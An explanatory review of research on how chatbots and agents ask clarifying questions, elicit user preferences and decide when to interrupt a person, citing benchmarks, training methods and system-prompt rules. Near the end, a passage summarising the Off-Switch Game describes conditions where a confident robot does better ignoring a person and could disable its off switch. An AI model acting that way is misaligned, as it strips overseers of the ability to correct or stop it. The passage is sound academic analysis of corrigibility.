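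The judge's verdicts matched the panel's consensus with a kappa of 0.78. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00, because the panel found only nine sycophantic responses. The judge missed three of them. A judge that labelled every response non-sycophantic would have agreed with the panel on 64 of the 73. For the scores from 1 to 5, the correlation between judge and panel was only 0.23.

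The people and the judge may also have understood the task differently. When raters thought a model had refused a request, they usually also scored it as less sycophantic (the correlation between the two ratings was 0.71). For the judge, the correlation on the same responses was 0.07. Three other language models that Keough tried on a larger sample also treated refusal and flattery as fairly separate. This makes it less likely that the low correlation was a quirk of one judge, but it can't show that the models' idea of sycophancy is closer than the raters' to what users would recognise as flattery.

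## Who repairs misunderstandings in conversations with chatbots

Few users rate a chatbot's replies, but many judge a reply in their next message, for instance by correcting it. Researchers can use these messages to see how often users and chatbots fail to reach common ground, and who repairs the misunderstandings. In the logs they have studied, users did most of the repair.

### Models and people at the same point in a conversation

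In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues compared models with people in roles that depend on common ground. They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, covering English lessons, emotional support and appeals for charity. At each turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled the human's and GPT-3.5's messages for grounding acts, which are moves that build or check common ground.

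In one lesson, a student explains that being leader of the class is like being president or mayor. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?", whereas GPT-3.5 congratulates the student. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. Human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for the model. They clarified in 3.1% of their messages, and the model never did.

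When the model did ask a follow-up question, it often asked at a different moment than people did. Kappa between its follow-up questions and the human ones averaged only 0.11. People don't fully agree with each other on the right moment either, with a kappa between 0.30 and 0.48 on the emotional support conversations, depending on the act.

The team tested whether training was a cause. Teaching the open model Mistral 7B to imitate example replies had no clear effect on its agreement with people, but preference training reduced it. After preference training, the model asked fewer follow-up questions. It made more acknowledgements, but their placement matched people's less closely. In other models, trained on real human preferences, grounding acts became rarer overall.

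The preference data for Mistral may explain part of this. A question appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones. Someone comparing two single replies sees a full answer next to a question, but the question only helps a turn later.

Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary raised its follow-up rate to 42.3%, well above the human rate, but kappa rose only to 0.26, so the instruction did little to teach the model when to ask.

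### Seven grounding acts

*Navigating Rifts* used real logs instead of simulated turns, and counted moves by both users and chatbots. The table illustrates its main categories with the travel assistant.

| Act | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | Asks what the other meant, or heads off a possible misunderstanding | The assistant asks, "Short stay or short flight?" |
| Follow up | Builds on what the other said by asking for more | The user likes the itinerary and asks for a hotel near the station |
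| Acknowledge | Signals understanding | The assistant replies, "I see, a week in Rome" |
| Repair | Corrects the other's misunderstanding | The user writes, "No, I meant quick to get there" |
| Reformulate | Repeats their own request in other words | The user changes "a quick trip" to "the shortest flight" |
| Restart | Opens a new session within 30 minutes with a corrected or reworded request | The user gives up on the chat and asks again in a new one |
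| Over-respond | Gives more than the other reasonably asked for | Asked for a departure time, the assistant adds a packing list |

Clarifying and following up are easy to confuse, which caused much of the early disagreement among the human annotators. *Grounding Gaps* mentions that it helps to put "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K., do you mean the airport?" sounds odd because the speaker has not yet understood, so it is probably a clarification. "O.K., which hotel would you like?" sounds natural, so it is probably a follow-up.

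GPT-4o-mini labelled the logs, and Shaikh and colleagues checked its labels against 108 messages that three of them had labelled by hand. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of true cases it found and the share of its labels that were correct. F1 averaged 0.75 across the acts and was 0.67 for clarifications, but the hand-labelled sample contained only seven clarifications. Small errors can greatly distort the measured rates of rare acts. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly labelled one message in a hundred as a clarification, these errors would make up half of a measured rate of 2%.

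### What the logs show

Two of the three sets of logs came from chatbots. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI models that people agreed to share in return for free access, and the other set came from Bing Chat, a commercial service. The third, MultiWOZ, contains conversations in which one crowd worker played the assistant and another the user, on tasks such as booking a hotel.

| Measure | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
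|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that repair or reformulate | 23% | 7% |
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistants' turns that over-respond | 45% | 5% |

Restarting a conversation adds to the users' share of the repair work. WildChat users with several sessions began 10.7% of them by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

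The paper's main finding is that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify. The humans in this comparison are the chatbots' own users, who clarified in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the chatbots. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. On this measure, the chatbots clarified about as often as human assistants, and the gap comes partly from users having to clarify twice as much. The result can still count against the chatbots, because if their users run into three times as many misunderstandings, an assistant that tried to prevent them would need to ask more often than a human booking agent does.

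Chatbots and human assistants differ more clearly in the follow-up figures, but their tasks differ here too. A booking agent can't reserve a table without knowing the day and the number of guests, whereas a chatbot can write a story from a one-line request. Shaikh and colleagues accept that these differences make direct comparison difficult. The MultiWOZ sample was also small, with 490 conversations and 980 messages. If assistants wrote half the messages, their 2% comes from about ten clarifications.

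*Grounding Gaps* offers a fairer comparison because the person and the model responded to the same conversation. Human teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6%. This is better evidence that models ask less often than people do, although it comes from an old model playing a teacher.

Repairs and reformulations also cluster in the logs. In WildChat, 12% of users' first reactions repaired or reformulated something, and after one such turn, the chance that the next would do the same was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figure rose from 8% to 32%. The paper describes failures as compounding, which suggests that preventing the first would prevent some of the later ones.

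Another explanation is that some requests are hard from the start. Suppose 80% of conversations carry a 5% chance of trouble at every turn and the other 20% carry a 40% chance, with no turn affecting the next. Overall, trouble then occurs in 12% of first turns:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12

The chance of trouble in the second turn, given trouble in the first, is

(0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.40²) / 0.12 ≈ 0.28

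This almost reproduces the WildChat figures without any compounding. An early repair is therefore a useful warning that a conversation is going badly, but we can't tell from the logs how much an earlier question would have helped.

### RIFTS and its forecaster

If some requests cause trouble whatever the reply, a system might recognise them before replying. Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on WildChat conversations. They inserted a label after each user message for what the user did in the next one. The resulting forecaster uses a new request, without any reply to it, to estimate how the user will react.

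They used these forecasts to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real requests. For each kind of reaction, they took requests that the forecaster had predicted correctly and kept those with the most confident predictions. The predicted reaction determines what a model should do:

- If the user is likely to follow up, the model should ask a follow-up question. One such request asks for help a week before a powerlifting meet.
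- If the user is likely to repair, reformulate or clarify, the model should clarify. "I need to remove a heart" is an example.
- If the user is likely to do none of these, the model should simply answer, for instance when asked which of two slogans is better.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23%. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on about 2% of the rest. Since 139 of the 578 test requests needed no question, a model that never asked one would score 24%. The average therefore mostly reflects that these models hardly ever asked.

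The team then used a forecaster to decide when to add an instruction to clarify or follow up. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%. A separate forecaster, trained on other conversations, had chosen the test requests, so the system had not seen the answers. But both forecasters were trained in the same way on the same kind of data and probably respond to similar cues, so the test favours this method over one that judges vagueness differently.

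The quality of the RIFTS labels depends on the forecaster, which had an average AUROC of only 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Its scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.67 across the four reactions. The labels should be more reliable than these scores suggest, because RIFTS keeps only forecasts that were confident and correct. But a correct forecast shows only that one user reacted as predicted to one older model's reply. That user may have been correcting a poor answer to a clear request.

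Some of the examples are doubtful for this reason. The expected response in RIFTS to "What causes tailbone pain?" is a clarifying question, although a short list of common causes would satisfy many people. A clarifying question is also expected when a user asks the model to predict a football match. The 2025 paper explains that models lacked the current information, but a model with web search can look up recent results and answer.

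### Do newer models ask more?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested later models on a benchmark called VagueBench. They built it by removing information from complete requests to a commercial assistant, so they did not have to guess what was missing. One complete request is for a summary of an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. The first vague version replaces "summarize" with "work on", which hides the goal. The second keeps only "Help me work on this article".

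When only the goal was vague, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 1.6% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.8%. When details were missing too, the figures were 10.8%, 3.6% and 8.4%. Newer versions of these models exist, but the results show that models several generations after those in RIFTS still usually answered without asking first.

The researchers also tried to make an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. The table shows how often it asked a question under each method.

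| Method | Goal vague | Goal and details vague | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Planning questions to reduce uncertainty | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Training on the value of each question | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompted model asked clarifying questions about complete requests slightly more often than about requests with a vague goal. *Grounding Gaps* found the same excessive questioning with GPT-3.5. This pattern suggests that a general instruction to ask questions is a poor remedy.

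The training method scores each question by what happens after it is asked. At each stage of a conversation, another model proposes several questions and a simulated user answers them. A question's reward depends on the missing facts it uncovers and the average result of conversations that continue from there, with a penalty for longer conversations. Training then makes the higher-scoring questions at each stage more likely. Comparing two single replies can't show what a question leads to, because the comparison ends before the user answers.

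Zhang and colleagues scored final answers by how well they covered the user's full requirements without unsupported assumptions. Training raised this score from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests and from 0.49 to 0.64 on those with a vague goal. The score also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked anything, so much of the gain may come from better answers in general. The larger gain on the vaguest requests is the strongest evidence that the questions themselves helped.

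The simulated users make asking clarifying questions look easier than it is. They supply a missing fact whenever a question asks for it, and their preferences never change. Real users give partial answers or lose patience, so the researchers treat the gains they report as an upper bound. VagueBench also treats every vague request as needing a question, although many users would be happy to see a first attempt.

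### What developers tell assistants to do

Developers use system prompts as well as training to influence how often an assistant asks clarifying questions. Anthropic has long favoured answering first. In an earlier version of its *system prompts*, it told Claude to do its best with an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and to avoid overwhelming people with more than one question per response.

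The company explained its reasoning in its April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. According to the prompt, when minor details are missing, people usually want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask at the start only if it can't answer without the missing information, for example because the user forgot to attach a file. If a tool such as a calendar or a search could answer its question, Claude should use that before asking the user. Neither *Grounding Gaps* nor RIFTS considered the option of looking things up.

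Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, omits that section but keeps the older rule, with exceptions that call for more questions or fewer. If someone wants a medicine dose for a child and gives neither age nor weight, Claude has to ask for both, because a small error could harm an infant. If Claude suspects that a user is in a mental health crisis, it should express concern and offer resources rather than ask questions to assess the person's safety. *Grounding Gaps* had used such questions as a prime example of what a human professional would ask. A chatbot that asked exactly what a therapist asks would break Anthropic's rule, so matching human experts may be the wrong target in some settings.

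OpenAI's rules leave more to the model's judgement. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (thezvi) lists a guideline that models should state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. In a later version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The model should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants.

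Stating an assumption is a useful compromise in chat. "Assuming you want the shortest flight, here are three" gives the user an answer and makes a misunderstanding easy to spot. The stated assumption works like a paraphrase in Clark and Schaefer's terms, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a fitting reply alone.

### Answering first or asking first

A full answer can be cheaper for the user to correct than a question is to answer. The user may have to think about a choice that would never have mattered, whereas a wrong draft may need only a few words of correction. Suppose p is the chance that the assistant guesses correctly, c is the cost of a wrong guess and q is the cost of answering a question. Counting only these costs, asking is worthwhile if

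(1 − p) × c > q

Suppose an assistant has a 70% chance of correctly guessing what kind of summary a user wants. If correcting a wrong summary takes 40 seconds, guessing adds 12 seconds on average, which is less than the 15 seconds needed to ask. But if the assistant is about to buy a £150 non-refundable ticket, even a 95% chance of being right leaves an expected loss of £7.50, and most people would rather answer a question first.

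A draft can also help users find out what they want. One EvalGen user found this hard to know before seeing an output, and someone who can't yet say how formal a letter should be may recognise the wrong tone as soon as they read it. A longer interview can reveal some of these preferences, but it takes more of the user's time.

The case for answering first depends on the user noticing the mistake and the assistant handling the correction well. The second condition is doubtful. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a test by Philippe Laban and colleagues, who gave models the same information either in one message or spread over several. Spreading it out reduced performance by up to 33%, compared with 39% for earlier models. Answers to clarifying questions also arrive over several messages, so asking first doesn't necessarily avoid the problem.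 Restarting with one complete request may be sensible for the user.

Asking clarifying questions can also make users less likely to notice mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three responses, two of which broke a requirement in the brief. In the lock example, one response met the user's wish to install the lock themselves, but delivery would take two weeks and the brief required installation within one.

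Participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing each response, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted 60% of responses with a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. After discussing the installation, they may have assumed that the assistant had understood everything about it.

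The participants who answered questions also accepted more of the correct responses, 76% compared with 61% in the other group. They accepted correct responses more often than faulty ones by 24 percentage points, almost the same as the other group's 22. They were more willing to accept any response, but no worse at telling correct responses from faulty ones. Some of that willingness was reasonable, because the responses they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group got options chosen at random. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of receiving responses that matched their preferences better.

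If users accept 52% of faulty answers after the assistant asks questions and 39% when it doesn't, questions must cut the number of faulty answers by more than about a quarter to reduce the number that users accept (39/52 = 0.75). Well-chosen questions could do that when missing information causes the faults. They could not have done so in this experiment, because every planted fault broke a requirement that the assistant already had.

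## Letting a model interview a person about preferences

A clarifying question settles one request, but a system that makes many decisions for the same person, such as choosing their news every morning, needs to know much more about what they want. People find it hard to write all of that down. For example, most people who say they like tennis articles wouldn't think to mention whether they follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve.

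People could instead label examples by marking which articles they would read. But each label reveals little, since a yes to an article about Serena Williams's serve could mean an interest in tennis, in technique or in Williams.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tests another option, first described in 2023, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model interviews a person, and a model then uses the transcript to predict that person's decisions. The study compared three kinds of interview against written prompts and labelled examples.

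| Method | What the person does | Example for news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Describes their preferences in a paragraph | "I like science, especially space, but not finance" |
| Labelled examples | Says yes or no to real articles | A story from a collection of 160,000 |
| Generated edge cases | Says yes or no to articles that the model invents | A made-up guide to yoga and mental health |
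| Yes-or-no questions | Answers questions about general preferences | "Do you like reading about health?" |
| Open questions | Answers in their own words | "What are your hobbies, and why do you enjoy them?" |

For the three kinds of interview, GPT-4 received a description of the task and the conversation so far, and was told to write the most informative next question. For articles, it was also told to cover many topics instead of exploring one in depth. The labelled examples were drawn either at random or from each of 15 groups of similar articles in turn.

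### From an interview to a prediction

In an invented interview, the model asks Amira what she does in her free time, and she says she runs and cooks. It asks whether she reads about running. "Training plans, yes," she replies, "but not race reports." When it asks about cooking, she says she wants only recipes that take less than half an hour.

Amira then says yes or no to some new articles. A model reads the transcript and estimates the probability that she will say yes to each one. Suppose it gives 0.8 to a plan for a first half marathon and 0.3 to a report on a race in Berlin. She says yes to the plan and no to the report, so the model gave her actual answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, an average of 0.75. If the average was 0.55 without the transcript, the interview raised it by 0.20. The model's parameters don't change, because the transcript is part of its prompt.

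Li and colleagues also wanted to reward methods that learn quickly, so they calculated the gain after each minute and measured the area under the curve. If two methods both have a gain of 0.10 at five minutes, but one climbed steadily and the other reached 0.10 within two minutes, the faster one scores higher.

### Results with 388 people

Each participant spent up to five minutes using one method in one domain, and each combination had 19 to 31 participants. They then judged 16 articles, 28 situations in which someone might steal a loaf of bread, or 54 strings of text that might be email addresses. The email task measured what people thought an address should look like, which is closer to a belief than a preference.

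Open questions did significantly better than written prompts for articles and email addresses, and for articles they also did significantly better than both kinds of labelled examples. For moral judgements, the interviews were more helpful than knowing nothing about the person, but not significantly more helpful than a written prompt. In the first version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) counted an improvement over written prompts in seven of ten comparisons, or six when they left speed out of the measure.

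The email result is weaker than it looks, because only the generated edge cases led to significantly better predictions than having no information about the person. Open questions beat written prompts partly because predictions based on the prompts were slightly worse than those made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

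Speed also accounted for some of the interviews' advantage. On accuracy at five minutes alone, the interviews still tended to lead, but fewer of the differences were statistically significant. The interviews seem to have gathered most of their useful information early, so extending them might have added little.

The email results weakened further when GPT-4o made the predictions from the same transcripts. One participant had said that an address did not need a full stop after the @ sign, and GPT-4o wrongly predicted that they would reject "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues call the participant's answer noisy, but the model may have misread a clear answer, since someone who doesn't require a full stop can still accept an address that has one.

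Participants generally rated the interviews as no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and rated judging edge cases and answering yes-or-no questions as less demanding. People who wrote prompts also overestimated how much of their preferences they had covered. For articles, they rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

An interviewer can lose the benefit of this easier format by staying on one topic for too long. Mixtral, an open model, performed about as well as GPT-4 overall, but it asked one participant question after question about post-apocalyptic fiction. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

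### A longer interview about the wrong things

An hour of questions about a person's life may not help to predict their decisions at all, even though five minutes of questions about articles helped to predict which articles people would read. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults about ten areas of psychology, with follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

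The model's accuracy was 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. The results are consistent with an improvement of at most about three percentage points. For the 26 people who also answered four fixed follow-up questions, accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

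Su and colleagues had another model look for the cause of each error on the multiple-choice questions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The interviewer had asked for stories about the person's life, which rarely revealed how that person would settle a particular conflict. GATE's questions were about the same kind of decision that the model later had to predict. An assistant that will manage someone's inbox should therefore ask which emails can wait rather than ask for stories about their life.

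### Training a model to ask

GATE prompts a model that has no special training in asking questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) train a model by rewarding questions that make a person's preferred answer more likely.

1. GPT-4 reads an invented persona and a request, such as one for a pasta recipe, and writes a reply to suit that person.
2. The model in training sees only the request. It holds ten short conversations with another model that plays the persona.
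3. The researchers keep the conversation that makes GPT-4's reply most probable.
4. They fine-tune the model on its questions from that conversation and on its own final reply, then repeat the process.

The score for a conversation s is

log p(g | t, s)

Here t is the request, g is GPT-4's reply, and p is the probability that the original, untrained model assigns to that reply. If the persona is vegetarian and GPT-4 has written a lentil recipe, a question about diet makes the recipe much more probable, but a question about kitchen size probably doesn't.

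Andukuri and colleagues created 25,500 persona-request pairs and kept 500 for testing. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original's on 72% of test cases. With other models playing the personas, the best results were 65% and 62%. When the researchers left the final replies out of training, the model learned to keep asking questions and lost the ability to answer.

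Better questions account for only part of the gain. When the original model wrote the final replies using the trained model's conversations, its win rate peaked at 57%, so much of the improvement came from the trained model learning to use the answers. No real users took part, and GPT-4 both wrote the target replies and judged the results, which favours replies that suit GPT-4's version of each persona.

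In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start from a complete user profile, remove answers step by step, then train a model to ask the questions that would recover them.

CollabLLM rewards the course of a whole conversation, so it can also teach a model to make suggestions or show a draft. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a conversation as

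R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + E

S measures success at the task, E is an automatic judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and λ sets the penalty for length. For each possible reply, the method simulates three continuations, each two turns long, and averages their scores.

For coding, λ is set to 0.0005. If an assistant guesses what the user wants and produces faulty code after 1,000 tokens, with E at 0.3, the score is 0 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. If it asks a question first and produces working code after 800 tokens, with E at 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4. A reward based only on the first reply would not reflect this gain.

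Wu and colleagues report that training improved task performance by a relative 18.5% on average over the same model prompted to ask questions. The share of coding problems solved rose from 11.0% to 13.0%, and the share of hard mathematics problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

In another study, 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. One participant complained of having to repeat information. In a separate test, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but it also raised the share for clear questions from 10% to 28%.

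### Simulated users who answer too neatly

STaR-GATE and CollabLLM train on conversations with simulated users, who may be easier to interview than real users like those Zhang and colleagues used. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that in customer service conversations, 1% of messages from GPT-4o playing a user were short, compared with 29% of messages from real people. The simulated users were also more polite and gave more specific information, which created an "easy mode" for the systems being tested.

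Wu and colleagues tried to make their simulated users less helpful by telling them to start with vague requests, make mistakes and avoid detail. A stronger remedy is to train the simulator on what real users write. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare the results.

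Training an assistant with a simulated user that was only a model told to play the part made no detectable difference, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. On a benchmark of real requests, a larger simulator produced a better assistant only if the simulator had learned from real messages. More elaborate role-playing instructions helped, but simulators that had learned from real messages still produced better assistants.

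CollabLLM used role-playing and still did well with real people, so the method can work. Its simulated users had a finished document or a known solution to work towards, which may have kept their answers useful. But success with simulated users is not enough to show that an interviewer works with real people. Li and colleagues found that simulated participants roughly predicted which methods would do best with real people when the task involved articles or email addresses, but not when it involved moral judgements.

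### Questions that change the answer

An interview may shape the preferences it is supposed to discover. If a model asks whether it is acceptable to steal bread from a large company that would not notice, the person may start to give more weight to the size of the victim. *LLMREI* (2025), which tested a chatbot that interviews people about what they need from new software, found that the chatbot's suggestions occasionally changed the direction of the conversation.

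To check whether being interviewed changed people's views, Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a prompt. Similar proportions of the two groups said yes to each question. This suggests that the interviews didn't cause large shifts in one direction, but shifts in opposite directions would have cancelled out. The moral task had 30 people in the written group and 91 in the interview groups, so a difference of up to about 20 percentage points on a single question could have been due to chance. Writing a prompt could also have changed people's views.

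Some influence is welcome. Participants said the interviews raised points they had not considered, especially about moral judgements and email addresses, and a person may prefer the opinion they reach after thinking about a hard case. A system can reduce unwanted influence by asking an open question before it offers examples, much as Dietz has experts make notes before a model suggests criteria. A developer can also randomise the wording or order of the questions and check whether people's later decisions change.

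### Questions that reveal too much

A useful question can still be intrusive. If a model asks about diet before suggesting a recipe, the answer may reveal the person's religion or an illness. Li and colleagues warn that a small amount of information can sometimes predict a wider range of personal characteristics, though they don't know whether interviews carry more of this risk than written prompts.

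The one-hour interviews provide some evidence for the concern, because they revealed something about participants' personalities without helping GPT-5 predict their decisions. With the interviews, GPT-5 identified participants' Myers–Briggs personality type within two guesses 54% of the time, up from 33%.

Neither STaR-GATE nor CollabLLM includes a penalty for intrusive questions. A developer could add one, let people skip questions, and delete the transcript once the person has approved a short list of preferences. Narrower questions also help. For a recipe, it is enough to ask "Are there any ingredients you avoid?" without asking why. Mixtral's results suggest that people could also use an open model for the interview, running it on hardware they control and keeping their answers there.

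### Reading a preference back

A system can state what it has inferred and let the person correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used this approach in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. The system described their preferences on ten dimensions that a language model had identified beforehand, such as emotional depth for films.

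After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about their preferences in plain language. One group could keep or remove each inference. Another could change the strength of the preference, for instance from "love" to "indifferent". Suppose someone chooses a moving drama over a spoof because they like the lead actor, but the system infers that they love emotional depth. They can correct the inference straight away.

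The system then looks for the weights θ that minimise

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The middle term discourages extreme weights. In the last term, θ̄ stands for the weights implied by the person's corrections, and μ sets how strongly these count. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the corrections changed accuracy on choices the system had not learned from.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
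|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove an inference | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Change its level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The 0.7-point fall was not statistically significant. Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices, so they are probably most useful for new users.

In all four cases, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections, even where the corrections had not improved accuracy. A person's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that the summary will predict their decisions. As Zheng and colleagues found with clarifying questions, people can feel better understood and still accept a faulty answer.

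A better check combines the summary with new cases. The news assistant could tell Amira that it will show her training plans and leave out race reports, then ask her to choose between a few unfamiliar articles before it reveals its predictions. If she chose a report on her own running club's race, that might show that the rule needs an exception.

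## When an agent should stop and ask

Even a thorough interview will not cover every choice an agent later faces. When such a choice comes up during a task, the agent can guess what the person wants, look for the answer itself, or interrupt the person to ask. Decision theorists compare these options by the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before acting. Asking makes sense when that expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

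### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent's best guess about what the user wants has a 70% chance of being right. Acting on a right guess is worth 10 points, and acting on a wrong one loses 20. On average, acting gains

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

An agent that asks first and gets a correct answer gains 10 points, minus the penalty for asking. If its guess has a 70% chance of being right, asking is better than acting when the penalty is below 9. If the chance is 95%, acting gains 8.5 on average and the limit falls to 1.5. The earlier rule for chat assistants gives the same limits, since a wrong guess is 30 points worse than a right one. Multiplying 30 by the chance of a wrong guess gives 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

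Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped put meetings in the calendar. LookOut used the wording of a message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking.

Two thresholds separate these options. Suppose a wanted appointment has a value of 10, an unwanted one has a value of -20, doing nothing has a value of 0, and asking a question subtracts 2. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 0.2, act if it is above 0.9, and ask in between. If the user is busy and a question subtracts 5, LookOut should ask only if the probability is between 0.5 and 0.75.

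The best time to ask also varies. Horvitz found that users wanted time to read a message before accepting help, and more time for longer messages, so the program LookOut based the delay before its offer on the message's length. If the user ignored a question, LookOut showed an apology and disappeared.

A yes-or-no question, such as an approval prompt, can be worth less than an open one. In the first example, the user could tell the agent what to do instead of its guess. If the user can only allow or refuse the guess, and a refusal is worth 0, asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. That is 6 more than acting without asking, compared with 9 more for an open question.

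### Why an uncertain machine might defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar calculation to study whether a robot would let a person turn it off. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and give the person a chance to stop it. With the numbers above, these options are worth 1, 0 and 7, so letting the person decide is worth 6 more than acting at once.

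In general, the gain from deferring is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

U is the plan's value to the person, E is an average and P is a probability. The first term is how much better deferring is than switching off, and the second is how much better deferring is than acting at once. In the example they are 7 and 6. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by deferring. It gains whenever it is unsure whether the plan would be good or bad for the person.

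This result assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person but is unsure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out the assumption that the person knows the plan's value and the robot does not. The result also assumes that the person chooses rationally and that waiting for the decision has no downside.

A robot has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. Suppose a good plan gains 10, a bad plan loses 20, and the person refuses 10% of good plans and allows 10% of bad ones. A robot that is 70% sure its plan is good gains an average of 5.7 by deferring and only 1 by acting on its own. But a robot that is 95% sure gains 8.45 by deferring and 8.5 by acting, so it does slightly better by ignoring the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should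 not give the child an off switch.

A robot that is certain of the plan's value has no reason to defer to a person who might be wrong. Overconfident machines are therefore hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the robot in their game can learn about the plan only from the person. A robot with other ways to learn might have a reason to disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

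### Several agents sharing one person

People now often run several agents at once, and one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. Wang, Liu and Wang model this problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026). Each agent has one task, such as buying equipment, and lacks one fact it needs, such as the longest acceptable delivery time.

Time is divided into short periods, and in each one an agent can search past records for the missing fact, do other work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working until the reply comes, withdrawing the question if it finds the fact first. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. A central program makes all these choices and tries to minimise the total burden of delays, searches, notifications and answers.

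Each failed search makes it less likely that the fact is on record at all. After k failures, the probability that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Here p is the initial chance that the fact is on record, and α is the chance that one search finds a recorded fact. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. The fact is on record for 60 of them, and the first search finds it for 30, a success rate of 0.30. Of the 70 tasks left, 30 have the fact on record, and the second search finds it for 15, a success rate of 0.21. The third finds it for 7.5 of the remaining 55, or 0.14.

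An agent with no other work should search until it reaches a certain number of failures, then ask. Once its question is waiting and the person is unavailable, another search is worthwhile only if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

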